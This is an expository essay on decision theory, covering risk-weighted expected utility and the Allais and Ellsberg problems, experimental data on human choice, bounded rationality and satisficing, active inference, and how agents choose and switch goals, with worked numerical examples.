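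The rule works because an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the chance of getting something strictly better (Easwaran 2026, *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*). Choosing B over A raises the chance of getting nothing from 0 to 1%, which adds $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$ to the weight of that outcome. Choosing D over C also raises the chance by one percentage point, from 89% to 90%, but adds only $0.11^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.0021$ to the weight.

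Buchak also proves a representation theorem. Preferences that satisfy certain axioms, strictly weaker than those for expected utility, determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The two sides can therefore argue about which axioms rationality requires instead of about formulas.

Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that a million dollars isn't a final outcome, because it could lead to a wonderful life or a miserable one, so Option A is a gamble too. As Buchak (2017) reports in *Replies to Commentators*, they replace the utility of each prize with a bell curve centred on its original value. If the standard deviation is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form $p^x$ produces the Allais pattern.

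Buchak gives two answers. The first changes the assumptions about the prizes. Perhaps $5 million is only 1.3 times as good as $1 million, and a million dollars usually turns out well but has a small chance of turning out badly. With suitably lopsided curves, $r(p) = p^2$ produces the pattern up to a spread of about 0.17. The second answer is that people who consider Allais's problem treat the million as simply good, as the wording of the thought experiment encourages. This defends the reasoning behind the choices but leaves open whether the rule would recommend them to someone offered real money.

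### When the probabilities are unknown

Buchak's rule doesn't help with a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose odds they know.

No single probability function fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow adds the same probability to both options. A risk function can't remove the conflict, because it never gives a less likely win more weight. One response is to describe beliefs by a range of probabilities, such as "between 0 and 2/3" for black, but the agent then needs another rule for choosing when probabilities are ranges.

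### Does such an agent do badly over time?

Agents that violate independence may be open to money pumps. James Joyce raises a related problem for Buchak using the example of an agent called Jacob, who values money in proportion to its amount and has $r(p) = p^2$. One bookmaker offers Jacob a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event of probability 0.3 occurs. A second bookmaker will buy the same ticket from him for 50 cents.

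Taken alone, the first ticket is worth $0.3^2$, or 9 cents, to Jacob, so he won't pay 10. Selling a ticket he doesn't own risks a loss of $1, which he values at $-1 + 0.7^2 = -0.51$, so he would want at least 51 cents to sell it. If he considers each offer separately, he refuses both and misses the guaranteed profit of 40 cents from accepting both.

Buchak replies that if Jacob knows both offers are coming, he should compare whole plans instead of considering each offer separately. Accepting both guarantees 40 cents, accepting neither gives him nothing, and accepting just one is worth −1 cent to him. So he buys the ticket and then sells it. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he may miss the profit, but he never knowingly turns down free money. An expected-utility maximiser also has to look ahead, so this requirement isn't specific to Buchak's theory.

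That answer works for Jacob because he is happy to carry out each step when he reaches it. Allais's problem is harder because the agent won't carry out the plan it initially prefers. Suppose the organiser first reveals whether the ticket is one of numbers 12 to 100, and pays $1 million if it is. If it isn't, the agent chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble is then worth $(10/11)^2 \times 2$, or about 1.65, so an agent with the risk function above takes it. But before the draw, a plan to take the gamble is the same as option B, which the agent likes less than a guaranteed $1 million. An agent that foresees its own choice would therefore pay in advance to have the gamble removed, like the agent that pays to lock the switch in Gustafsson's money pump.

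An agent who used McClennen's resolute choice would avoid this payment. Buchak says that Jacob will "formulate and execute" the best plan, but here the agent has to execute the plan even though it later prefers not to. So the defence of Buchak's rule works only if resolute choice is rational, and Gustafsson denies that it is.

### Putting the regret into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the table of prizes leaves out regret. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows that they gave up a certain million. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 also misses a million, but they had a 90% chance of getting nothing from the start, so their regret is likely to be milder. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

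The regret has to be severe, though. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, B's expected utility is 1.09 minus a hundredth of the regret's disutility. The agent therefore prefers A only if that disutility exceeds 9, which is nine times the utility of $1 million. The threshold falls to 2 if $5 million has a utility of only 1.3.

Regret also can't explain every case. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which the draw takes place after your death, the money goes to your children, and they never learn how you chose. Nobody will feel any regret, but you might still prefer A to B. The textbook therefore suggests including the risk itself in the outcome, which becomes "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk".

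It treats an example from the economist Mark Machina in the same way. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. If the outcomes are just "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the coin toss can't have a higher expected utility than both. If she cares about fairness, "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" is a different and better outcome than "Abbie gets it because her mother picked her".

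Such descriptions seem accurate, since people do care about fairness and risk, but they have two drawbacks. The first is that the principle no longer rules out any behaviour by itself. The textbook accepts this but argues that scientific theories usually need background assumptions to be testable. For example, we can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win, and then check whether their moves serve that aim.

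The second drawback is more serious. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure utility by how the agent ranks lotteries between outcomes. To measure the mother's utilities, we would have to offer her a lottery whose prizes include "Abbie gets the treat without any lottery". No such lottery is possible, so she can hardly have a preference about it. The redescription saves expected utility from Allais's problem, but we lose the usual way of measuring utility and the usual argument for maximising its average. Bolker and Jeffrey's approach may still work, because it uses preferences between propositions instead of lotteries.

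Joyce offers a simpler explanation of the Allais pattern. People may treat the guaranteed million as already theirs, so getting nothing seems a painful loss when they consider B but not when they consider D. Joyce and Buchak regard this shift in reference point as irrational. Buchak accepts that it explains some people's choices, but not all of them. In a 2003 study of a medical version of the problem, 14 of 38 subjects chose in Allais's pattern, and seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's and three combined them. That is far too few people to show which explanation is more common.

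### What people choose

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues tested theories of choice on 9,831 pairs of gambles. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. The participants included 14,711 American online workers, according to *SimBench* (2025), which uses the data to test language models. In one question, participants could choose either a machine with a 95% chance of paying $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1, or a machine that paid $21 or $23. They received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus and paid nothing if they lost.

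For each theory, Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks to find the version that best fitted the data. The expected-utility model could use any utility function. Prospect theory could also replace each probability with a subjective weight. They tested the models on about 1,000 problems that they had left out of the training, and measured how often each model predicted the majority's choice:

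| Model | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.81% |

Expected utility predicts the majority's choice fairly well, only 3.4 percentage points behind a neural network with no theory built in. But this measure ignores the size of each majority. When Peterson and colleagues compared errors in the predicted proportions, predictions improved most when the value of one gamble could depend on what the other offered. This is evidence against any theory that values each option separately, including Buchak's, as a description of how people choose.

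The mixture model keeps much of this accuracy in a form people can interpret. It switches between two utility functions, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and between two ways of weighting probabilities, one of which exaggerates small chances. If every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will still choose the worse gamble.

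Some of these departures may be due to carelessness. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compares the online data with an earlier laboratory study. When one gamble offered at least as good a chance as the other of reaching any given sum of money, and a better chance of reaching some sums, between 84% and 100% of laboratory subjects usually chose it, compared with 62% to 97% of online workers. A model trained on the laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers assumed that 27.6% of the online workers were guessing and that the rest were less precise. These assumptions closed more than half of the gap between that model and one trained on the online data.

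Later models still draw on psychological theory. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues feed the predictions of a psychological model into a machine-learning algorithm, and the combination outperforms deep learning on large datasets. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for short formulas. The search rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory, and its best formula depends on how far each gamble beats the other.

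### Do people stand by their choices?

Accurate predictions of people's choices don't show whether people regard their violations of axioms such as independence as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 subjects, mostly students, whether they wanted various axioms used to make choices for them. For independence, 83% said yes, but 75% of those subjects then violated it when choosing for themselves. The researchers showed subjects such conflicts and let them change anything. Across six axioms, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

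Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design inflated support for the axioms, partly because it presented them alongside absurd opposites. They removed the opposites and showed 237 subjects which results of the two lotteries would occur together. Only 40% endorsed branch independence, the axiom that replacing a result shared by both lotteries with another shouldn't change a preference between them, compared with 82% in the earlier experiment. Across four axioms, about a quarter of the response patterns were clearly either mistakes or intentional violations. Of these, 70% were intentional, meaning that the subject kept violating the axiom and ended up rejecting it.

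The second design may have the opposite bias, since Herweg and colleagues picked lotteries in which avoiding regret gives people a reason to violate the axioms. But in each experiment, people who endorsed an axiom violated it about as often as people who didn't, so asking people which principles they accept is a poor way to predict their choices.

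## What becomes of the claim when the best plan cannot be computed?

An agent can choose the best plan only if it can find that plan, whatever its attitude to risk. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ sequences of actions to choose from, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about 3,000 years to get through them.

Uncertainty makes the problem far larger because a plan must then specify what to do after each possible observation. If each action can have two visible results, a 20-step plan has to cover about a million situations, and the number of possible plans is a 1 followed by more than a million zeros.

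An agent can use the Bellman equation to find the best plan without checking plans one by one, but only if the number of states is manageable. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, imagines an agent that distinguishes situations by 300 yes-or-no properties. It faces $2^{300}$ possible situations, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe ($10^{78}$, by the estimate he cites).

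Counts like these can exaggerate the difficulty, though. In another of Pollock's examples, a table holds 300 blocks, and each of 300 buttons makes a robot arm try to remove a different block. Removing a block earns \$100 and pushing a button costs \$2. Each block has an even chance of being greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent gets 300 pushes, and between pushes it can pay \$1 to see which blocks are left. It could reach roughly $10^{744}$ states of knowledge, but people quickly see that the best plan is to push each button once and never look.

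*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) notes that efficient algorithms exist for a Markov decision process whose probabilities are known. But no efficient algorithm finds the exact best policy when the agent doesn't know the probabilities or can't see the whole state.

Leonard Savage saw that this was a problem for his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, so this person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that changing the theory to allow for the cost of thinking would "entail paradox", but he couldn't prove it.

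### Taking the first option that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people carry out such calculations in complex situations. He proposed a simpler procedure, now known as satisficing, in which the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide to accept the first offer above \$15,000. This threshold, or aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

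Looking for a good enough option instead of the best one can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ legal sequences. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position instead of the best move, he cut the number of sequences he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

Stopping at the first good option can even be optimal. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be \$10,000, \$15,000 or \$20,000, and has to accept the last one. The third day's offer is worth \$15,000 on average, so the seller should accept nothing lower on the second day. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth about \$16,667 on average, so the seller should accept only \$20,000 on the first day. Simon derives the general rule that the lowest price the seller should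 accept is the expected sale price if the seller waits.

But working out this price requires almost complete information about the chances of future offers. Simon's seller doesn't have that information, so he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. The optimal seller and the satisficing seller follow the same kind of rule but set the threshold differently.

When all the options are available from the start, satisficing is harder to describe as maximisation. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes someone who wants a hotel room for less than \$150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast included. This person might reject an excellent \$100 room six miles away and then book a barely satisfactory one for just under \$150. They would probably prefer the first room if they saw the two side by side.

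If we give every satisfactory room a utility of 1 and every other room 0, the person counts as a maximiser. But this function doesn't predict which satisfactory room they will book. That depends on the order in which they look at the rooms, which isn't part of any ranking of outcomes.

### Counting thought as a cost

We might try to keep maximisation by making the objective account for the time and effort of thinking. The courier's route B takes 28 minutes on average and route A takes 30. If working this out takes 3 minutes, the courier will arrive sooner on average by taking route A immediately. So perhaps a rational agent maximises $U(\pi) - C(\pi)$, where $U(\pi)$ is the utility of policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ is the utility lost by evaluating it.

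But the courier has to judge beforehand whether the calculation is worth doing, and this judgement takes time too. Ortega and colleagues point out that $U - C$ is another function to maximise, usually a harder one, and that maximising it has costs that $C$ leaves out. Adding those costs creates a third problem with further costs, and so on. They conclude that no agent can fully account for the cost of its own deliberation.

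Simon raised the related objection that agents generally don't know what it would take to find more options. If they did, we could say how long they ought to keep searching. He thought this lack of knowledge was why simpler models were useful.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different rule. The agent starts with a default policy $p_0$, which gives the probability of each action before any deliberation. It ends with the policy $p$ that maximises

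$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{D(p, p_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \text{where } D(p, p_0) = \sum_x p(x)\big[\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p[U]$ is the expected utility of $p$, and $D(p, p_0)$ measures how far $p$ diverges from the default $p_0$, with a value of zero when $p = p_0$. A higher $\beta$ reduces the penalty for a given divergence.

The logarithm comes from a model of search. An agent draws options at random until it hits a target that has probability $q$, which takes $1/q$ draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require their measure of search effort to change smoothly with $q$, to be higher for less likely targets, and to add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a multiple of $-\log q$ meets these conditions. By this measure, narrowing eight equally likely routes to one takes three times as much effort as narrowing two to one.

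Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give the solution:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{y} p_0(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}$$

Suppose an agent has two actions, with utilities 1 and 0, and by default chooses each half the time. If $\beta = 1$, the agent chooses the better action with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%. If $\beta = 5$, the probability is about 99%. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the agent's behaviour approaches its default, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, it approaches that of an ordinary maximiser.

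At $\beta = 1$, always choosing the better action would raise expected utility to 1, but subtracting the divergence of 0.69 would leave 0.31. Choosing it 73% of the time scores 0.62. The best policy also depends on the agent's default. If the agent takes the worse action 90% of the time by default, it should choose the better one only 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and 94% at $\beta = 5$.

An agent can follow this rule without calculating any of these probabilities. It can draw an action from the default, accept it with probability $e^{\beta(U - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest possible utility, and draw again if it doesn't accept. With two actions and $\beta = 1$, it always accepts the better one when drawn and accepts the worse one 37% of the time, so it ends up choosing the better one 73% of the time.

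This is a form of satisficing with a random threshold. It works well for large problems because the number of policies the agent has to inspect depends on how utilities are distributed among them, not on how many there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million policies whose utilities ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged about a third. With $\beta = 10$, the agent inspects about 19 policies on average before accepting one, and the accepted policy has an average utility of about 0.89.

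### Does this stop the regress?

Ortega and Lee argue that the new rule avoids the same regress, even though it looks like another objective with a penalty subtracted, because the agent never reasons about the penalty. It tries to maximise ordinary utility and runs out of resources. To an outside observer, the interrupted search looks like a deliberate trade-off between utility and information.

This avoids the regress, but it changes the purpose of the objective. The rule describes how the agent appears to behave and doesn't specify how long it should think. Something outside the rule, such as a deadline or the size of a brain, has to set $\beta$.

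Whether an interrupted agent fits the rule also depends on how it searches. Suppose an agent draws twice from two equally likely actions and keeps the better result. It gets the better action 75% of the time, however much the two differ in utility. The rule also gives 75% when the difference is 1 and $\beta$ is about 1.1, but with the same $\beta$ and a difference of 3 it gives 96%. So the rule makes a prediction that some limited agents won't match, at least if we fix the default and $\beta$ in advance. If we can choose the default freely, any policy fits, because we can call that policy the default and give every action the same utility.

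Other theorists accept the regress and try to show that it ends. Thorstad describes one kind of model in which they keep adding decisions about how to decide, through infinitely many levels, until further levels add no new options. With another kind, they try to show that, beyond some level, more deliberation about how to deliberate always leads to the same action. These results may show that a rational answer exists, but an agent with too little time to compare routes is very unlikely to work through an infinite hierarchy.

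Thorstad himself thinks we should judge each level separately. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be a sensible general strategy, because checking all of them would take too much effort. The strategy can be rational even though this answer and the reasoning that produced it are not.

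The best way to keep the norm of maximising expected utility seems to be asking separately whether the courier took the best route and whether the courier spent a sensible amount of time choosing it. The courier doesn't have to answer the second question before acting. But no single maximisation then covers everything the courier does, because each one leaves out the time and effort its own calculation takes.

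### Improving plans instead of finding the best one

Pollock thinks the search for an optimal plan is a mistake even if we ignore the time and effort that thinking takes. He first argues that we can't judge actions one at a time. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once might damage the springs, but it could still have a higher expected value than carrying either metal alone. If there is time for two trips, the agent should carry the gold on one and the silver on the other. Comparing single actions would lead it to carry both at once, so it has to compare plans.

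However, plans can always be extended. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivering it to office 1 is worth 8 while delivering it to office 2 is worth 7. Delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery might be worth 11, but delivering it to office 1 and then recharging would be worth 12, and some longer plan will be worth more still. If a rational agent may adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it can hardly ever adopt one.

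A plan for the whole of the agent's remaining existence couldn't be extended, but no realistic agent could construct one. Pollock therefore proposes that an agent should keep a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. The value of a change $C$ to the master plan $M$ is the difference it makes to the whole:

$$MEV(C, M) = EV(M \Delta C) - EV(M)$$

Here $M \Delta C$ is the master plan after the change. The agent should make the change if this difference is positive. For example, a robot truck that plans to buy fuel at one station may learn of a cheaper one. Adding a second stop there would make the master plan worse, since the tank needs filling only once, but replacing the first stop with the second would improve the plan.

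The agent acts on the best plan it has found so far and replaces it whenever it finds a better one. This differs from satisficing, in which an agent settles for a plan once it is good enough.

Pollock's argument is convincing about short plans, but it doesn't show that no plan of any length is best. If an agent has finitely many actions and a fixed lifespan, there are finitely many complete plans, and at least one has the highest expected value. That plan can serve as a standard even if nobody can find it. Pollock also uses expected value to compare master plans, so he drops the requirement to reach a maximum but keeps the objective function.

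His rule also does not specify which changes the agent should consider. An agent that already plans to carry both metals in one trip has to drop that plan and add two others at the same time, which it might never think to do. Adopting goals and looking for ways to reach them is one way to narrow the search.

Limits on computation may even support the idea that agents store utilities. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock argues that an agent that cares about 150 features of the world couldn't store a ranking of all their combinations, since there would be at least $2^{300}$ items to rank. If it stores a number for each feature and normally adds them up, it needs only a few hundred entries, plus some for exceptions, such as ice cream being worth less after a dill pickle. This is a reason to expect agents to store numbers of some kind, but it assumes that most values simply add up, and people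 usually can't report such numbers.

### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, instead describes a limited agent's goal as a probability distribution over observations. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is improbable under this distribution, so the creature puts on a coat so that it observes the temperature it expects.

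The surprise of an observation $x$ is $-\log g(x)$, where $g$ is the goal distribution, so unwanted observations are the surprising ones. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

The first term is expected surprise. The second is expected information, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world, $z_t$, from each observation $x_t$.

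Suppose a courier sees only whether the parcel arrives on time, and the goal distribution assigns probability 0.9 to "on time" and 0.1 to "late". As before, the parcel always arrives on time by route A, and arrives on time with probability 0.8 by route B.

| | Expected surprise | Expected information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Route B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

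The courier takes route B, although it is more likely to be late, because the trip will reveal whether the crossing is open.

Without the information term, this would be ordinary expected utility maximisation. As Levine points out, if we define the utility of a series of observations as the sum of $\log g(x_t)$, minimising expected surprise maximises expected utility. We can turn any bounded utility function over observations into a goal distribution in this way. The two theories therefore agree whenever every available policy brings the same amount of information. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, expect them to converge if the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned everything about it.

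In other cases they differ. An expected-utility maximiser might also try route B if what it learned could improve later deliveries, but the courier in the table takes route B even on the last delivery before retiring. The strength of the goal also affects the courier's choice. If the distribution gives 0.99 to "on time", route A wins by 0.01 to 0.43. Expected utility gives the same answer for both distributions, since with two outcomes only which is better matters. The courier's information term has a fixed size, so the scale of the utilities affects the choice.

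Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. An expected-utility maximiser has to consider everything it might later do with a fact to work out what the fact is worth, while the active-inference agent assigns it a value straight away. Active inference also saves work by letting the agent choose its beliefs from a limited family instead of updating them exactly. But the agent still has to find the policy with the lowest score, and with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, it has as many sequences to compare as before.

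The common objection that an agent avoiding surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens, applies only if surprise depends on what the agent predicts rather than what it wants. The information term also gives the agent a reason to leave the room. However, that term can make the agent seek information it has no use for. An agent whose model of the world includes a fair coin gets 0.69 units of information from watching each toss, even if nothing depends on the result.

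Millidge and colleagues trace this information-seeking to a difference between two objectives. An agent can try to make its observations as probable as possible under the goal distribution, which amounts to maximising utility, or it can try to make the distribution of its observations match the goal distribution. If the goal distribution gives one observation a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the agent controls which occurs, a maximising agent always produces the more probable one, while a matching agent produces the other a tenth of the time. Matching keeps the agent's possible observations varied, and varied observations can carry more information about hidden states. Expected free energy isn't identical to either objective, but like matching, it encourages information-seeking.

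When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although they would win more by always choosing the better one. Millidge and colleagues suggest that matching a goal distribution could explain this puzzling habit, depending on what these people want. Choosing in those proportions wins on 82% of trials, so it is the best match for someone whose goal distribution gives winning a probability of 0.82. Someone whose goal distribution gives winning a probability of 0.9 or more should always choose the better option, as a utility maximiser would.

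## Can one objective explain how an agent chooses and switches its goals?

An agent that can't compare every possible plan can still adopt a goal and look only for ways to reach it. But then it has to choose the goal and decide when to stop pursuing it. It does this through a set of processes called executive control. For example, a courier delivering a parcel has to keep hold of that goal when other things compete for attention, pause it to buy fuel, resume it afterwards and drop it if the customer cancels.

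The Bellman equation finds the best action for a given reward but doesn't supply the reward. Some psychologists and AI researchers conclude that a fixed objective describes how agents pursue goals, but not how they choose them. The main reply is that one objective can cover both if the state is described in enough detail.

*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013) collects papers on AI systems that select and manage their own goals. Designers want such systems because they can't work out in advance which goal is right for every situation. One paper, by Robert Bobrow and colleagues, describes a simulated driver that follows a route through a city. If the car hits ice as it begins to turn, a simple version of the driver turns the wheel further and crashes into a building. Another version detects that the car isn't responding as expected, suspends the goal of following the route and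 prioritises safety until it regains control. It then plans a new route because it missed the turn.

Switching goals helps this driver, but a single objective could produce the same behaviour. A driver whose objective rewards arriving and heavily penalises crashing should also stop turning the wheel, provided it knows how ice affects steering. The simple version's failure seems to come more from a poor model of the road than from the lack of a second goal.

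### Intentions that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. Once people have formed an intention, they tend not to reconsider it, so a person with limited time doesn't have to weigh all their options again at every moment. An ideal maximiser doesn't need such stable intentions, because it can compare all its options again whenever it learns something new.

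Bratman's work inspired a family of AI designs called belief–desire–intention architectures. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, describe the basic loop, in which the agent updates its beliefs, generates desires, selects a few as intentions, and carries out a plan to achieve them. More sophisticated versions first decide whether to reconsider their intentions. Rens and Moodley object that an ordinary Markov decision process, even one in which the agent can't see the whole state, has a single reward function, so the agent has to consider all its objectives at once and can't pursue one at a time for a fixed period.

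In their own design, the agent's desire for a goal $g$ grows for as long as the goal is unmet:

$$D(g) \leftarrow D(g) + 1 - S(g)$$

$S(g)$ is how far the agent believes the goal is satisfied, from 0 to 1. In the basic version, the agent pursues only the goal with the highest desire, but in a later version it can pursue several at once.

Suppose an agent intends to watch a film and then eat a snack. During the film, its desire to be at home keeps growing. The agent still tries to get the snack afterwards, because its current intentions take precedence over other goals. Without this rule, it might switch back and forth between goals. The agent drops an intention only if achieving it takes too long, for example because someone has stolen its wallet and it can't buy a snack.

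O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, propose that people value things differently before and after they adopt a goal. While choosing, people weigh costs and benefits carefully. Once committed, they care most about progress towards the goal. Someone might therefore spend a long time picking a film and then sit through a bad one. O'Reilly and colleagues think this is useful because constant second-guessing would prevent people from giving any course of action a fair try. A persistent lack of progress makes people reconsider, but they are more likely to change their plan than to abandon the goal.

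If this is right, just starting the film can change the value of watching the rest. No utility function over films alone can represent that change. But the theory starts partly from anecdotes, such as how hard it is to stop playing solitaire.

### Choosing goals that bring good surprises

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an objective for choosing goals. In the simplest case, a goal is a state $g$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in $g$ and 0 otherwise. Let $V_g(s)$ be the expected discounted total of these rewards, starting from state $s$. The agent chooses its goals in a second, higher-level decision process, whose actions are choices of goal and whose state includes facts about the agent, such as what it has learned so far. Gershman calls this process's value function a subjective function because it depends on the agent as well as the task.

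An agent that always chose the goal with the highest value would pick the nearest achievable one again and again. After solving a maze, it would stay at the exit or keep repeating the same route. Gershman therefore suggests that agents choose goals by their expected prediction error. If $\hat V_g$ is the agent's current estimate of $V_g$, the prediction error at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

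This is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated. When we add up the discounted errors, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the expected total is

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

So the expected prediction error is the true value minus the estimated value. (This assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the errors accumulate.) Suppose an agent can choose between four mazes:

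| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a maze it has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solve a new maze it could learn | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Solve a maze it knows is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve a maze it wrongly thinks is easy | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The agent chooses the new maze. As it learns the route, its estimate rises to 0.6, the expected error falls to zero and the maze stops attracting it. While working on the maze, the agent still looks for the most efficient route, because subtracting a fixed estimate doesn't change which route is best.

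Gershman also considers a mixture, $V_g - (1-\alpha)\hat V_g$, in which familiar goals keep some of their appeal. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new maze scores 0.5 and the mastered one 0.45, but if $\alpha$ is 0.8, the mastered maze scores higher, at 0.72 to the new maze's 0.56.

The agent cannot tell from $\hat V_g$ alone which goals it is underestimating, because $\hat V_g$ is already its estimate of $V_g$. It needs other evidence, such as how quickly it has been improving at similar tasks. Gershman accepts that the agent has to anticipate its prediction errors and that the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm.

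Another difficulty is that the theory can explain opposite behaviours by making different assumptions about the agent's estimates. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic testing, which fits the theory if they are too optimistic. Pigeons sometimes prefer an option that gives food half as often as another, provided coloured lights reveal early whether food is coming. This fits if the pigeons are too pessimistic. Gershman has some independent support for the second assumption, because the pigeons show this preference mainly when there is a long delay between the light and the food, which is when he expects them to underestimate the reward most.

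### Arbitrary goals, efficiently pursued

Gershman's theory implies that agents may choose odd goals but pursue them efficiently. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, found this pattern in 38 children aged four and five. Each child did one task to help the experimenter and a different task as a game.

In one task, the children had to get a pencil, either from a cup on a low desk or from the wall, where some pencils were so high that the children had to jump. Of the 19 children who did this task as a game, 13 took a pencil from the wall, compared with 7 of the 19 who were helping. If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large would arise about one time in ten, so this task alone is weak evidence that they did.

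The result was much clearer in the other task, where children fetched stickers from the middle of a spiral marked on the floor. All 19 children who were helping went straight to the stickers, while 12 of the 19 who were playing took a longer or harder way. Across both tasks, 25 of the 38 children chose a longer or harder way than necessary when playing, and 7 did when helping. The children's choices in play weren't random. Every child who chose a wall pencil in the game reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who didn't go straight to the stickers kept to the spiral.

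This is good evidence that children at play set themselves extra challenges and then meet them efficiently. It isn't specific evidence for expected prediction error, because the researchers didn't measure what the children expected. A fixed objective that includes a liking for challenges would also fit the evidence, as long as the state includes whether an adult has asked for help.

An agent that chooses a goal and then plans only for that goal may persist with it for too long. Gershman cites four studies from between 2002 and 2025 as evidence that people typically do this. He also describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris in which people made decisions in three steps. Participants tended to take an efficient route to a goal that had brought reward before, even when a different overall policy would have been better.

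Gershman suggests that stubbornness can be useful when many goals compete for attention, computing power is scarce or rewards are rare. If so, persistence that looks like a mistake in one experiment may come from a habit that works well overall. To find out, researchers would have to measure both what people gain and what they lose by not reconsidering their goals.

### Steering towards an ideal

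In *On Goal-Models*, AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes describing goals as goal-models instead of utility functions. A goal-model is like a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea comes from predictive processing, an approach closely related to active inference.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow". They score every possible state of the world, but usually by combining simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. Ngo calls goal-models "local but deep". An architect's idea of a great cathedral includes how all the parts fit together, but it may not give a meaningful score to a cathedral that falls short, or to a gamble between two flawed ones. Ngo thinks asking for these scores misses the point, because great architects keep moving towards their ideal and refuse to compromise.

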